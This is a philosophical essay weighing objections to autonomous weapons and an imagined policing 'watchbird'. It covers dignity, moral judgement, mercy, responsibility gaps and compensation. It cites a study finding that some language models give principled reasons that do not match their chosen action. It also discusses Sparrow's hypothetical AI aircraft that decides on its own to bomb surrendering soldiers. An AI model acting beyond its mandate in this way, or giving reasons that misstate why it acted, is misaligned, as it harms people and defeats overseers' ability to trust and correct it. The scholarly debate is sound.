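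It is hard to see how a death is more respectful because a person, rather than a machine, chose the target. Heyns concedes in a footnote that a rocket kills in the same way whether a person or a computer launches it. Renic and Schwarz accept that an autonomous weapon and a remotely controlled drone might leave the same burnt bodies, but they think the wrong lies in the process that selected the target.

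The German philosopher Dieter Birnbacher doubted that this process makes any difference to the dignity of the person who dies. He wanted to reserve the word for serious violations of an individual's basic claims, and crewed bombers can cause those as easily as machines can. Amanda Sharkey (2018), a computer scientist, had more sympathy for the objection. She concluded that autonomous weapons violate dignity in several senses of the word, but that other weapons and technologies do too. She advised opponents not to rely on dignity alone.

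Someone who holds the objection can accept that bombs and artillery also violate dignity. This is consistent, but it extends the objection from machines to most of modern war. Alternatively, they can argue that bombs are different because a human decides to use them. This is Asaro's argument again, and it has the same difficulty with the soldiers in the trench.

### Killing by category

Renic and Schwarz look for the wrong in how organisations kill people after sorting them into categories. In the Boer War, British commanders cleared the countryside in systematic drives and measured success by a weekly "bag" of killed, captured and wounded. In Vietnam, the American army counted bodies, and soldiers came to see anyone in a conical hat or loose black clothes as a potential enemy. A source told a journalist that analysts in the American drone programme called a man under surveillance a "selector"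 instead of using his name. Renic and Schwarz say that autonomous weapons are not morally equivalent to the worst of their examples, which include the Nazi camps.

Renic and Schwarz explain how ordinary people take part in such killing through three processes that the psychologist Herbert Kelman described in 1973. An authority approves the violence, so the people carrying it out feel that the decision is not theirs. The work becomes routine, divided into small tasks that raise no moral question. The victims come to seem less than human, which removes the usual inhibitions. Renic and Schwarz think autonomous weapons strengthen all three processes. Operators defer to a computer they don't understand, while engineers and commanders each handle one piece of the work. The computer processes a person as an array of pixels and calculates how likely that person is to be an enemy. They conclude that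 the system degrades the people who use it as well as the people it kills, because it leaves its users few occasions to make a moral choice.

The history Renic and Schwarz describe also counts against relying on human judgement. People did the killing in every case, and a person controlled each American drone. Human approval did not stop the killers from treating their victims with contempt. Renic and Schwarz grant that people often fail in this way. They reply that machines lack even the capacity to do better, which may be true, though the history doesn't show it.

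The history better supports the prediction that an organisation which kills by category will tend to widen the category. Renic and Schwarz note that the drone programme began with confirmed terrorists of the highest rank and expanded to less important people as the strikes became routine. The watchbirds' definition of murder also widens, though through their own learning. This is a serious objection to deploying them, but a contingent one, since a fixed standard and outside checks might keep the category narrow.

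### The dignity of the murder victim

A murderer also violates his victim's dignity, usually much more gravely than the machine violates the murderer's, and this may seem to give anyone who cares about dignity a reason to want the machine. Heyns replies that human rights are not about numbers. Torture is wrong even when it would save lives, and he thinks the same of machine killing. On this view, the victim's dignity counts as much as the murderer's, but dignity, like a right, limits what we may do to people and cannot be added up.

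The comparison with torture is somewhat persuasive. A captured bomber might deserve prison, but nobody may torture him to find his bomb. Similarly, Greco could be liable to be killed without being liable to be killed by a machine. Heyns points out that international law prohibits certain methods of execution, such as stoning, even where it permits the death penalty.

But torture and stoning are terrible largely because of what the victim goes through. Being killed by a machine need not involve more pain or fear than being killed by a policeman. The remaining fault is in how the decision to kill was made, and it is hard to believe that this is nearly as bad as torture. Greco can also avoid this death by lowering his pistol. If only the machine can save his victim, a government that refuses to use it lets an innocent man die to spare his attacker an indignity.

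Heyns adds that machine killing damages the dignity of the people in whose name it happens, because they give up making moral choices. Even if it does, protecting their own dignity would be a poor reason for them to let a stranger be murdered.

### The marksman and the machine

A man is holding a knife to a hostage's throat and has started to count down from ten. In one version of the case, a police marksman on a roof watches him through a camera, predicts that he will kill the hostage, and shoots him dead, saving the hostage. In the other, a police machine on the same roof receives the same images, makes the same prediction, and fires an identical shot at the same moment, with the same result.

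ICRC's *Autonomous weapon systems* (2018) quotes Heyns calling unmanned force in law enforcement an "affront to human dignity". In his terms, the marksman considered the particular man with the knife at the last possible moment and could have held his fire. That is a real difference from a machine, but it does not help the man with the knife, and the hostage would be dead if the marksman had held his fire.

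Asaro can argue that the marksman had the authority to kill because he made a judgement, whereas the machine made none. This does not require claiming that a human would have been kinder. But the officers who placed the machine on the roof also made a judgement. They knew about this man and this hostage, and they set the machine to fire only if the man was about to kill. If their judgement is enough to authorise the killing, Asaro's objection applies to the patrolling watchbird but not to the machine on the roof.

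Sparrow's account fits the case least well, because he is concerned with enemies in war. Police who have spent an hour trying to talk a man into dropping his knife are not obviously treating him as vermin when they switch on the machine. Renic and Schwarz would object that the machine reduces the man to a pattern in its data, and that no officer has to decide to kill him. But most of what they fear would come after many such shootings, when the police had stopped thinking about them.

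The Holy See does not dispute that armed defence can be legitimate, but it insists that the decision to take a life be made by a person who can be held responsible for it, such as the marksman, according to InfoVaticana's *La Santa Sede pide en Ginebra prohibir las armas autónomas* (2026). For Birnbacher, using the machine instead of the marksman would make no difference to the man's dignity. Jenkins and Purves would presumably ask which was less likely to hit the hostage.

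Suppose the marksman despises hostage-takers and gives this one no more thought than he would give a rat. He fires at the right moment and saves the hostage. Most people would think badly of him, but few would say he should not have fired. Like the machine, he did not recognise the man as a person. Heyns, and Renic and Schwarz, can answer that he was at least capable of it, and that no machine is. But he did not use that capacity, so it is hard to see how it could have mattered to the man he shot. If it matters at all, it matters as a fact about the killer, who could have acted for moral reasons when the machine could not.

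## The objection that machines lack moral judgement

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015) argue in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* that there is something wrong with letting a machine choose whom to kill, though Strawser had already defended remotely piloted drones and Jenkins and Purves later rejected Sparrow's objection. They wanted an objection that better engineering could not answer and that would not also condemn driverless cars, and they offer two. The first is that nobody can reduce moral judgement to rules, so a machine that follows rules will make moral mistakes. The second is that even a machine that always did the right thing would not do it for the right reasons.

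### Can anyone write down the rules?

The argument about rules goes roughly like this:

1. A computer can only follow instructions.
2. It could therefore exercise moral judgement only if people could reduce moral judgement to a list of rules.
3. They cannot, because any list will give the wrong answer in some cases.
4. So no computer can exercise moral judgement, and a machine that decides whom to kill will make moral mistakes.

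The third step comes from the philosopher John McDowell, who wrote in 1979 that however carefully someone drew up a moral code, cases would turn up in which "a mechanical application of the rules would strike one as wrong". Suppose a watchbird's rule is to stop anyone about to kill an innocent person, and a doctor is about to turn off a dying patient's ventilator at his request. An exception for doctors would protect her, but it would also protect a doctor who killed a patient for his money. The engineers could add a condition that the patient must consent, but his family might have bullied him into consenting.

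Jonathan Dancy goes further than McDowell and denies that moral judgement uses general principles at all. Purves and colleagues don't need to go that far. They point out that even philosophers who believe in moral principles, such as John Stuart Mill and W. D. Ross, thought that applying them takes judgement. Schieman (2022) similarly argues in *LAWS and the Law* that to follow the laws of war, a machine would have to cope with rules of very different kinds, words whose meaning varies, and reasoning that may draw on anything it knows. That is a problem for Arkin's ethical governor, which compares each attack with a list of prohibitions.

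But other kinds of mistake also kill people. Purves and colleagues describe empirical mistakes, such as taking a shovel for a rifle, and practical ones, such as making the right decision but firing too late, and they concede that machines might make fewer of both. In the blog essay *Should we stop killer robots?* (2015), John Danaher imagines a soldier with sound moral judgement who is slow and often misreads the scene, so he picks the wrong target 20 per cent of the time. The alternative is a machine with no moral judgement that picks the wrong target 5 per cent of the time. It is hard to believe that the soldier is the better choice just because his mistakes are not moral ones.

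Even if the argument about rules is sound, whether to use the machine still depends partly on how often its lack of judgement would lead it to kill the wrong person.

### Machines that learn from examples

Danaher also doubted that a machine needs written rules, since it could learn from a large collection of cases instead. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, now do something like this, learning from huge amounts of text and from people's ratings of their answers. They can explain why the doctor who obeys her patient differs from the one who wants the patient's money, although no programmer gave them a rule about ventilators.

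A trained model is a computer program, so in a sense it still follows rules, but McDowell was writing about principles that people could state and apply mechanically. A machine no longer needs principles of that kind, and nobody could state what a model has stored in billions of numbers. McDowell gives no reason to think that computation in general can't produce moral judgement, so the argument doesn't show that no machine could ever exercise it. Machines may still be bad at moral judgement, but researchers can test that.

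In 2025 Chiu and colleagues published the MoReBench test, for which professional philosophers listed the points that a good analysis of each of a thousand dilemmas should cover. The models' answers covered only about 60 to 75 per cent of these points. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, thought this was unfair because the philosophers had written lists and the models essays. When they asked three leading models to write lists for a hundred of the cases, the lists covered 84 to 89 per cent of the philosophers' points. In a wider comparison of eleven models, points listed only by a model outnumbered those listed only by a philosopher by more than two to one.

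These figures show that models can identify the considerations that matter, but they are weaker evidence of judgement. LLaMA 3.1 8B, one of the small models that Zhu and Lazar tested, captured 86 per cent of the philosophers' points. That was more than Google's much more capable Gemini 2.5 Pro captured, although LLaMA's essays had scored far lower than Gemini's. If such a weak model can do this well, listing considerations is probably the easy part of moral judgement. A watchbird would most need the ability to reach a reasonable decision about what to do, and Zhu and Lazar claim only partial support for the view that models have it.

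The test conditions also make the models look better than they are. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) object that most tests use prepared scenarios with the morally important features already highlighted, and rarely check whether a model notices that it needs more information. A machine over a dark street would have to pick out those features itself. None of the tests discussed here put a model in charge of a weapon, but Zhu and Lazar mention two studies that come closer to that machine's situation. In one, irrelevant emotional details shifted models' moral judgements by more than 30 per cent, even in fairly clear cases. In the other, models that could process video did far worse than people at recognising what social norms required in scenes filmed from a participant's point of view.

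A drawback of learning from examples is that a city council cannot read what a trained model has learnt. A list of rules would let the council check each rule before it approves a watchbird, and object to the one about doctors. Engineers may therefore have to choose between a standard that people can inspect and one that copes better with cases nobody foresaw.

### Good verdicts and moral reasons

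Someone can answer a moral question correctly without caring about morality. A student can write an excellent essay on why stealing is wrong and still steal. The same may be true of language models, and *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (Kasat, Singh and colleagues, 2026) looks for signs of it.

Kasat and colleagues gave six well-known dilemmas to thirteen models and classified more than 600 answers by the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's stages of moral development. People at the lowest stage want to avoid punishment. About half of adults reason mainly from laws and social rules, and only about 20 per cent reach the top two stages, where people appeal to abstract principles. The top two stages accounted for 86 per cent of the models' answers, with little variation between dilemmas. Some models also appealed to abstract principles but then chose an action that fitted a lower stage. The researchers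 call the overall pattern "moral ventriloquism", meaning that training has taught the models to sound morally mature without the development that normally produces such reasoning.

The high scores are not very damaging, since a moral philosopher would probably also appeal to principles in all six cases. Reasons and choices broadly agreed in most of the models, but the mismatches are more worrying than the scores because they suggest that a model's stated reasons do not always produce its choice. Even if a watchbird could explain in eloquent moral terms why it killed Greco, the explanation would be weak evidence of why it did so.

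Even a perfect match between words and actions would not prove that a machine acted for moral reasons. Kasat and colleagues accept that behaviour alone cannot settle this. According to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), current models lack moral competence if the term is reserved for agents capable of motivation, responsibility and concern for others. Purves and colleagues mean something similar, and their argument about reasons would apply to a machine whose verdicts were flawless:

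1. Whoever decides matters of life and death ought to act for the right reasons.
2. Acting for a reason requires certain states of mind, such as beliefs and desires, or at least an attitude of treating something as a reason.
3. Machines have no such states of mind.
4. So there is always a moral reason against letting a machine decide whom to kill, even if it chooses exactly the people a good soldier would choose.

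### The sociopath and the racist

To support the first step, Purves and colleagues describe a sociopath who takes no pleasure in hurting people but does not see the harm as a reason to refrain. While his country is fighting off an invasion, he joins the army, perhaps because he loves following orders, and kills scores of enemy soldiers. He spares civilians and never uses excessive force, though not for moral reasons. In a companion example, a racist soldier obeys the same rules but kills because he hates the enemy's ethnic group.

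Most people would find it disturbing for a government to send sociopaths to war. Purves and colleagues conclude that sending a machine should be disturbing too, because it resembles a sociopath. They acknowledge that some sociopaths will get into any army. But they think expecting a few to slip through is importantly different from adopting a policy of deploying large numbers of them, which a government would be doing if it bought autonomous weapons.

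The examples are less convincing than they look. One reason to keep a sociopath out of the army is that he might do something terrible when nobody was watching. The example rules this out, but it is hard to forget while imagining him. The racist is also a poor model for the machine, which hates nobody. (It could still make more mistakes about one ethnic group than another, but that is a contingent objection.)

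Leveringhaus (2022), in *Morally Repugnant Weaponry?*, distinguishes a tradition that judges a killing by the killer's intentions from one that asks whether the target was liable to attack. If liability is what matters, Greco has no complaint about the watchbird's lack of moral reasons. To show that motives matter, Purves and colleagues borrow an example in which someone gives Mary flowers, which is generous if done to cheer her up but spiteful if done to make her boyfriend jealous. The spiteful motive is a reason to think badly of the giver, but if a man is about to murder Mary, she will want someone to stop him, whatever that person's motives.

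Dombrovszki (2021), in *The Unfounded Bias Against Autonomous Weapons Systems*, suggests that the right intentions may be needed only higher up the chain of command. A commander can send a machine to protect innocent people, and would then want it to lack moral feeling so that it carries out his orders exactly. Purves and colleagues could answer that the commander's good intentions do not extend to the machine's choice of a particular person. This reply is close to Asaro's complaint about judgement, and the example of the artillery crew shelling a trench raises the same difficulty for it.

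*Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?* (2022) replies to this objection by comparing the machine with the soldiers it would replace. Real soldiers will probably act for the right reasons, but some will act from hatred or revenge. A machine cannot act for any reason, right or wrong. If reasons were all that mattered, sending the machine could therefore be better than sending soldiers who were only likely to have good motives. Only an army of ideal soldiers would clearly be preferable to the machine.

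Engineers might one day build a machine with moral motives, but Jenkins and Purves (2016), in *A Dilemma for Moral Deliberation in AI*, worry that a sufficiently intelligent artificial agent might have moral standing of its own. People would then have to justify making it fight for them.

### Landmines, cars and what the authors concede

Purves and colleagues think a machine's inability to act for moral reasons always counts against using it, but that other reasons can outweigh this. One such reason would be machines behaving significantly better than human soldiers, for example by making fewer moral or practical mistakes. Their objection therefore does not rule out a watchbird that saves many people and rarely makes a mistake, although they do not say how much better than people it would have to be.

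Purves and colleagues accept an odd result about landmines. An ordinary mine explodes under anyone who steps on it, while an improved mine could recognise soldiers and let children pass. Their objection applies only to the improved mine, because only that mine would choose whom to kill, and it would do so without the right reasons. They reply that the improved mine could still be better overall because it spares civilians. This is consistent, but it is difficult to see what the improved mine makes worse, since it kills some of the same soldiers and spares the children.

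Driverless cars pose a different problem for the objection. A car whose brakes fail might have to swerve towards one person or another, and it could not make that choice for moral reasons either. Dombrovszki reports that Purves and colleagues answer that cars exist to carry people, not to kill them, and would rarely face lethal choices, whereas an autonomous weapon would make them all the time. Dombrovszki replies that a weapon used in a just war also has a good purpose, protecting innocent people. He adds that a fair comparison should count only the civilians the weapon kills by accident, since enemy soldiers are legitimate targets.

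Weapons may well need a stronger justification than cars because they have a different purpose. But this would be just as true if a morally perfect soldier were aiming the weapon, so it does not show that a machine's lack of motives is part of the reason.

Purves and colleagues say they are not much troubled if their argument also covers cars, since any machine that makes life-and-death decisions ought to meet a high standard. This position would lead to more injuries if it kept cars like Waymo's off the road. Their concession probably prevents that, because the injuries the cars avoid could outweigh the objection. But the watchbird's defenders can then use the same reasoning.

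### Declining to kill

Leveringhaus argues that replacing soldiers with machines removes the possibility of refusing to kill. Soldiers have often held their fire, even under orders to attack. An autonomous weapon attacks once it has selected a target that fits its programming, and nobody can revise the decision at the last moment. Leveringhaus argues that killing can be permissible and still undesirable, especially in war, where someone may die just for being in the wrong place. Pity or mercy can then be a good reason not to shoot, even if the enemy soldier has no right to be spared.

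A person can also decline to shoot because of doubt. A policeman sees a man point a pistol at a cashier, reaches for his own gun, and then notices a film crew behind the counter. Arkin's governor would also hold its fire if it were uncertain about its target, but it might identify the pistol with high confidence and lack the information to recognise that the scene is being filmed. Kilov and colleagues say researchers have done too little to test several skills, including noticing that relevant information is missing. A better machine might acquire that skill, so only the part of Leveringhaus's argument about mercy is an objection in principle.

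Leveringhaus makes only modest claims for the argument. It also counts against weapons that most armies accept, such as systems whose supervisors have almost no time to intervene. Because nobody owes the enemy soldier mercy, saving enough lives could justify giving up the chance of it. He thinks the number would have to be large, and that the machine's defenders have to prove it would save that many.

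A soldier who can choose to hold fire can also choose to kill without orders. Prosecutors charged Staff Sergeant Robert Bales with murdering seventeen civilians after he left his American base in Afghanistan without permission and went on a shooting rampage. A machine that worked as intended and could attack only enemy soldiers would not have done this. According to *In Defense of Virtuous Autonomous Systems*, human combatants commit war crimes with "frightening frequency". A comparison of soldiers with machines should therefore count the people soldiers like Bales murder as well as those merciful soldiers spare, and it is not obvious which number is larger.

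In reply, Leveringhaus doubts that machines can identify enemy soldiers well enough to replace troops on the ground, so armies would still have men like Bales. He adds that a fully armed machine can do far more damage than one soldier. Both points may well be right, but they are about what machines can do and how armies will use them, so they would not count against a small, accurate machine that stopped murders.

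The watchbird would also take away less mercy than an autonomous weapon that replaced a soldier, because it seldom replaces anyone who might have chosen not to shoot. When Greco aimed at the stranger, for example, only Greco could decide not to kill.

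## The objection that no one answers for a wrongful killing

A watchbird that kills the wrong man can't be put on trial, as a policeman could be. Sparrow (2007) argued in *Killer Robots* that it is wrong to use highly autonomous weapons because there may be nobody to hold responsible for their crimes.

Sparrow imagines an aircraft, flown by a sophisticated artificial intelligence, that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly want to surrender. The machine does this for reasons, though bad ones, and not because it has malfunctioned or misread the scene. Perhaps it calculated that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden, or that the bombing would frighten other soldiers. A human pilot who did the same would face a charge of war crimes, and Sparrow asks whom to charge when the pilot is a machine.

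The designers are to blame if they were negligent. But they may have warned the army that the machine sometimes attacks the wrong targets, in which case the army took on the risk. They also built it to learn from experience, so it can make choices that they did not intend and could not have predicted. Sparrow compares blaming them for those choices to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

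Armies would rather hold the commanding officer responsible, as they do when artillery shells land in the wrong place. Sparrow accepts this for weapons that are unpredictable only in the way shells are. But if the machine really chooses its target, which a shell doesn't, the officer would be blamed for a decision she did not control.

That leaves the machine, which its owners could lock up or destroy. Sparrow thinks this would be punishment only if the machine could suffer, and if people would feel they had wronged it by making it suffer when it was innocent. A machine like that would have the moral standing of a person, so sending it to die in a soldier's place would defeat the purpose of building it. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* calls this the "no appropriate subject of punishment" objection.

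The bombing is therefore an example of what philosophers call a responsibility gap, a wrongful harm for which it would be unfair to hold anyone responsible. Sparrow thinks a just war requires someone who can answer for the deaths in it, because the dead deserve that respect and their families are entitled to know who was responsible and why. The laws of war would also do little good if nobody could be prosecuted for breaking them. He accepts that accidents happen in any war, and objects only to weapons that typically leave nobody to answer for the deaths they cause. Sparrow thinks that announcing that the commanding officer will take the blame would only replace an injustice to the casualties with one to the officer.

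Sparrow's argument applies only to autonomous weapons in his sense, which have something like their own beliefs, desires and values and can revise them. The basic watchbird is closer to an artillery shell, and the people who release it would remain responsible. The version with learning circuits is closer to Sparrow's aircraft, and Gelsen made the same distinction between the two versions fifty-four years earlier.

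### Child soldiers

Sparrow compares these machines with child soldiers. A child can make choices that his commander doesn't control, but is too young to be fully responsible for them. So when a child army kills civilians, Sparrow thinks nobody is responsible for the deaths.

Simpson and Müller draw the opposite conclusion from the same example. The Lord's Resistance Army, a rebel group led by Joseph Kony, abducted children in and around northern Uganda and made them fight. Simpson and Müller think Kony and his lieutenants are clearly responsible for the people those children killed, because they gave the children weapons and led them into situations where unjust killings were likely. By the same reasoning, a learner driver's partial competence does not excuse an adult who gives him the keys to a car and lets him drive off alone.

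They accept that responsibility gaps can exist. In 1993 two ten-year-old boys in Britain abducted and murdered a toddler, James Bulger. If their parents could not reasonably have foreseen it, nobody was fully responsible for his death. But nobody had armed the boys or sent them out, whereas a government that deploys a killing machine has armed it and sent it out, so its generals and politicians can't excuse themselves by saying the machine made its own decision. Schieman, in *The Soldier's Share*, also holds that the ordinary morality of war is enough to settle who is to blame when an autonomous weapon kills wrongly.

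This is a good reply to anyone who thinks a machine's autonomy is an excuse in itself. But Kony is easy to blame because arming children is wrong however well they behave. A general who deploys a thoroughly tested machine that makes fewer mistakes than soldiers has not obviously done anything wrong. If the machine still kills an innocent person, the comparison with Kony does not show that the general is to blame. Simpson and Müller agree that he might not be, and they draw on engineering to explain why.

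### Bridges and malaria pills

An engineer builds a bridge to a standard, because no bridge can survive everything. The standard might cover temperatures from minus 20 to 50 degrees, moderate earthquakes and trucks of up to five tons. Simpson and Müller call it the tolerance level, the degree of reliability that a dangerous system must meet. Setting it means weighing the cost of a stronger bridge against the value of the bridge, the harm its collapse would do, and who would suffer that harm.

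Suppose the bridge collapses and people die. If someone drove a seven-ton truck over it, the driver is to blame. If the engineer put too much sand in the concrete, she is to blame, and so, probably, is the inspector who passed it. But if the bridge met its standard and was swept away by a flood of a kind expected once in three hundred years, nobody is to blame, because the money needed to make it strong enough to survive that flood could have done more good elsewhere.

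With some products, a single failure doesn't show whether the product met its standard. Mefloquine, a drug that prevents malaria, makes some patients hallucinate. Suppose it should do this to no more than one patient in a thousand, and a patient called Andy hallucinates. To tell whether the drug is safe enough, we need to know how many other people have taken it and what happened to them. Simpson and Müller think the company that sells it is responsible for Andy's hallucinations, since it knew the drug would harm some people, and may owe him compensation. But they don't think the company is to blame if the drug is as safe as it needs to be.

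As with the drug, one wrongful death does not show whether a killing machine was reliable enough. Engineers are to blame if they build it below the standard, commanders if they use it in conditions it wasn't meant for, and public authorities if they fail to regulate it. Even when all of them have done what they should, the machine may still kill some innocent people. Simpson and Müller accept that nobody might be to blame for those deaths, but deny that this makes it wrong to deploy the machine.

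Simpson and Müller seem to be right about blame. If everyone involved acted as they should have, insisting that somebody is to blame amounts to asking for a scapegoat. But a government could make any number of killings blameless by adopting a lax enough standard. Simpson and Müller can answer that the tolerance level for wrongful killings is a moral standard, which a government can get wrong, but they still have to show that the correct level is above zero.

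### Fair and unfair risks

The argument for demanding absolute reliability is that the people in danger get nothing in return. Simpson and Müller imagine the world of *The Wind in the Willows* if only Toads had cars, while Rats, Moles and Badgers walked. The walkers never agreed to the danger and gain nothing from the driving. Whenever a car runs over a Mole, somebody is to blame, usually a Toad. A rich country that sends robots to war may look like a nation of Toads, since its soldiers stay safe at home while the other side's civilians bear the risk of the robots' mistakes.

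To test this, Simpson and Müller borrow figures from the philosopher James Lenman. Twenty million people each have a 1 in 500,000 chance of dying from some danger, so forty of them will probably die. Lenman compared policies E and F, and Simpson and Müller added G and H.

| Policy | Risk to each person | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1 in 500,000 for everyone | 40 |
| E | 1 in 1 million for everyone | 20 |
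| F | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people, 1 in 100,000 for the other million | 11 |
| G | None for 10 million people, 1 in 1 million for the other 10 million | 10 |
| H | 1 in 2 million for everyone | 10 |

Policy F leads to fewer deaths than E, but a million people would face five times the danger they faced before, for the sake of everyone else. That would be hard to justify to them. Policy G is unequal too, but nobody is worse off than if the government had done nothing. H is fairer than G and leads to no more deaths, so a government that can choose H should. If it can't, rejecting G would leave everyone in greater danger for the sake of equality.

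Simpson and Müller think robots in war could resemble policy G. Without the robots, human soldiers would fight the war, and they also kill civilians by mistake. If the robots kill fewer civilians, the civilians gain too, though less than the soldiers who no longer have to fight. Similarly, if a council builds a dam above a valley that often floods, the villagers face a new danger, that the dam will burst, but they are less likely to drown than before.

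So they would regulate these machines rather than ban them, and they propose two conditions. The risk of unjust death for civilians must be lower than it would be with an all-human army, and as low as the technology can feasibly make it. A machine that meets both conditions might still be wrong to use for other reasons, such as making wars too easy to start.

### Who bears the false alarms in a city

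The test needs some adapting for the watchbird, which for most residents replaces some of the risk of murder rather than an army. A resident should therefore ask whether it lowers her total risk of being wrongfully killed, by either a murderer or the machine.

Suppose a city of a million people has a hundred murders a year, which is ten for every 100,000 residents. The machine prevents seventy of them and kills ten harmless people. The figure of ten is invented, and a real machine might kill far more. If the murders and mistaken killings both fall evenly across the city, everyone's risk of being murdered or mistakenly killed drops from ten in 100,000 to four. This includes the residents the machine will kill, since nobody could have known beforehand who they would be.

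Now suppose all ten false alarms fall on the same group of 50,000 people, perhaps because they have an illness whose symptoms resemble the signs of murder. Their risk of being murdered drops from ten in 100,000 to three, but the machine adds a risk of twenty in 100,000 that it will kill them, so their total risk of wrongful death more than doubles. The city still has forty wrongful deaths instead of a hundred, so the two cases are equally good if we only count lives. But the second case is a version of policy F, which Simpson and Müller's test rules out.

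A machine can pass the test even if its false alarms fall unequally. The 50,000 might instead live in a dangerous neighbourhood where thirty of the hundred murders take place. The machine would then cut their risk of being murdered from sixty in 100,000 to eighteen. Even if all ten false alarms fell on them, their total risk of being killed would be thirty-eight in 100,000, still much lower than without the machine. They could fairly demand that the engineers reduce the mistakes or share them out if this were possible without losing more lives, but they would have a reason to want the machine in the meantime.

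The result depends on how finely one divides people up. The neighbourhood as a whole may gain while its young men, who perhaps suffer nearly all the false alarms, lose. One of them may have a job and a way of walking that make a mistake about him almost certain, so that the machine never made him safer. A government can't pass the test by avoiding learning who such people are, so it would have to look for them before deploying the machine and do something to protect them.

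Unlike enemy civilians, city residents can vote on the machine. But a vote would not protect the 50,000 with the illness, because the other 950,000 would gain from the machine and could outvote them. Like the driverless car, the dam is too favorable a comparison for the watchbird, because nobody aims a dam at anyone.

### What a government owes the victims

The philosopher Linda Eggert points out that people can owe compensation for a harm without being to blame for it, because they caused it, benefited from it, or belong to the community that did it. If a watchbird kills a harmless man, the taxpayers it protects could owe his family compensation even if every engineer and official did their job well. His death differs from a death by lightning because he had a right not to be killed.

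But Eggert also thinks it is valuable for wrongdoers to put right what they have done. Other things being equal, a world in which they do so is morally better than one in which somebody else has to because there is no wrongdoer. This can conflict with reducing harm. One policy might lead to more wrongful deaths but leave killers who can be punished and make amends, while another might lead to fewer deaths but leave nobody who can be punished or make amends.

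In the invented city, the machine leaves ten families with nobody to hold responsible. Without it, seventy other families would each have lost someone to a murderer, who might at least have gone to prison. It would be strange to tell those seventy families that their relatives should have died so that the courts had somebody to convict. Eggert similarly concludes that preferring more deaths for this reason would be a kind of fetish. Redressing wrongs matters because people's rights matter, and the main point of a right not to be killed is to keep people alive.

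She leaves open how much accountability should count, and does not conclude that it counts for nothing. It might matter more if the machine saved very few people on balance. If it prevented eleven murders and wrongly killed ten people, the city might reasonably give up a net gain of one life to avoid ten killings that nobody would answer for. Accountability would then be a reason against the machine that other reasons could outweigh, which is a weaker claim than Sparrow makes.

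Compensation doesn't give a government permission to kill either. Eggert considers the objection that her view resembles the sale of indulgences, except that the government promises to pay after the sin. She replies that being able to pay afterwards doesn't make the harm any more permissible. The dead man can't receive the money. But compensation might give the government a reason to make fewer mistakes. Simpson and Müller suggest that the law might require absolute reliability even if morality doesn't, because this could prevent many unjust deaths.

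### How armies assign blame

Militaries already hold commanders responsible for harm they didn't directly cause. According to Filler (2026), in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, US Navy regulations make a captain responsible for her ship even when she is asleep in her cabin. If the crew negligently hits another ship, she may lose her command, because the Navy expects her to have trained a crew that could manage without her. Filler thinks commanders should answer for autonomous weapons on the same principle, and that any gap in accountability comes from institutions' choices, not the technology.

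Governments have accepted this, at least formally. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) reports that the parties to the UN convention on conventional weapons have affirmed that accountability cannot pass to machines, which must operate within a responsible chain of human command. In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens propose that a person of high enough standing could accept responsibility in advance for whatever the machines do, an arrangement they call a "blank check".

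Both proposals help to answer the complaint that blaming the officer would be unfair. A captain knows the rules when she takes command, and the person who signs the blank cheque has volunteered. But losing a command is much milder than going to prison, and agreeing to take the blame does not make someone guilty, since criminal courts usually require a guilty mind. *Warfare* notes that it makes more sense to punish a person who chose to use the weapon than to punish the weapon, but that it may seem unfair to punish him for something unpredictable. International criminal law can hold a commander responsible for crimes by his forces that he should have known about. But *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) points out that a very fast machine may give him no warning before the harm is done. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof would avoid the problem by making the state liable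 instead of an individual, under a new category of "war torts".

The larger problem is whether anyone will in fact be punished. On 29 August 2021, an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, including an aid worker and seven children. People controlled the drone and decided to fire. The Pentagon admitted a tragic mistake, but in December it said that nobody would be punished. Human control therefore does not guarantee that anyone will answer for a wrongful killing, and machines should be compared with real armies rather than with an imaginary one that punishes every crime.

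Machines could still make accountability worse. Filler warns of a "moral car wash", in which confidence scores and layers of procedure let leaders feel that a killing was technically authorised and not something they chose. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) describes an opposite danger, the "moral crumple zone", in which the operator nearest the machine takes the blame for failures that many other people caused. A junior officer who had a few seconds to stop a watchbird might be blamed in this way, while the people who bought it and set its standard kept their jobs.

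Stricter blame also has a drawback. In the early 1980s, a team at the American drug regulator was ready to approve a new kind of insulin after only four months. Henry Miller, who led the team, later wrote that his supervisor agreed the drug was safe and effective but refused to sign because a quick approval would look bad if anything went wrong. Officials who expect blame for every person a machine kills, and none for the people it could have saved, will have the same reason not to deploy it. Filler argues that a commander who refuses a more discriminating machine for the sake of his own moral safety is accepting harm he could have avoided.

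### An explanation for the family

The policeman noticed the film crew, but suppose a watchbird kills the actor pointing a pistol at the cashier. Even if the city compensates his mother and an inquiry finds that the machine met its tolerance level, she may still want to know why it killed her son.

Many political philosophers would take her side, because they hold that a state may use force against people only if it can justify this to them with reasons they could accept. Sparrow's claim that bereaved families deserve to know the reasons for a killing fits this view. So does Simpson and Müller's demand that a government justify a risk to each person who faces it, not just show that the population as a whole benefits.

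The mayor can defend the decision to deploy the machine by publishing its errors, showing that people like the actor were safer with it, and explaining why gentler methods would not have worked. The mayor will find it harder to explain why the machine killed this man. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* describes a distinction by the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci between having nobody to blame, nobody who can explain what happened, and nobody in a position to prevent it. The mother's complaint is about the missing explanation, and the city could sack an official without giving her one. If the watchbird uses a trained model, the engineers may only be able to say that it classified her son as a murderer with high confidence.

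A policeman could at least tell her what he thought he saw, though he might misremember it or lie to stay out of prison. A machine can record the information it used and the options it rejected. Filler thinks such records could make it easier to hold people to account, but he insists they can't replace a person who answers for the killing, because a record can show how a machine reached a result without anyone having to defend it.

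Some harms are acceptable even though nobody can explain why they fell on one person and not another. Doctors may be unable to tell Andy why he was the one who hallucinated, but that is no reason to withdraw the drug. Andy took the pill for his own protection, though, while the actor agreed to nothing and was killed by the city's machine as someone about to commit murder. Unlike the drug company, the city therefore owes its victim a public statement that the accusation against him was false.

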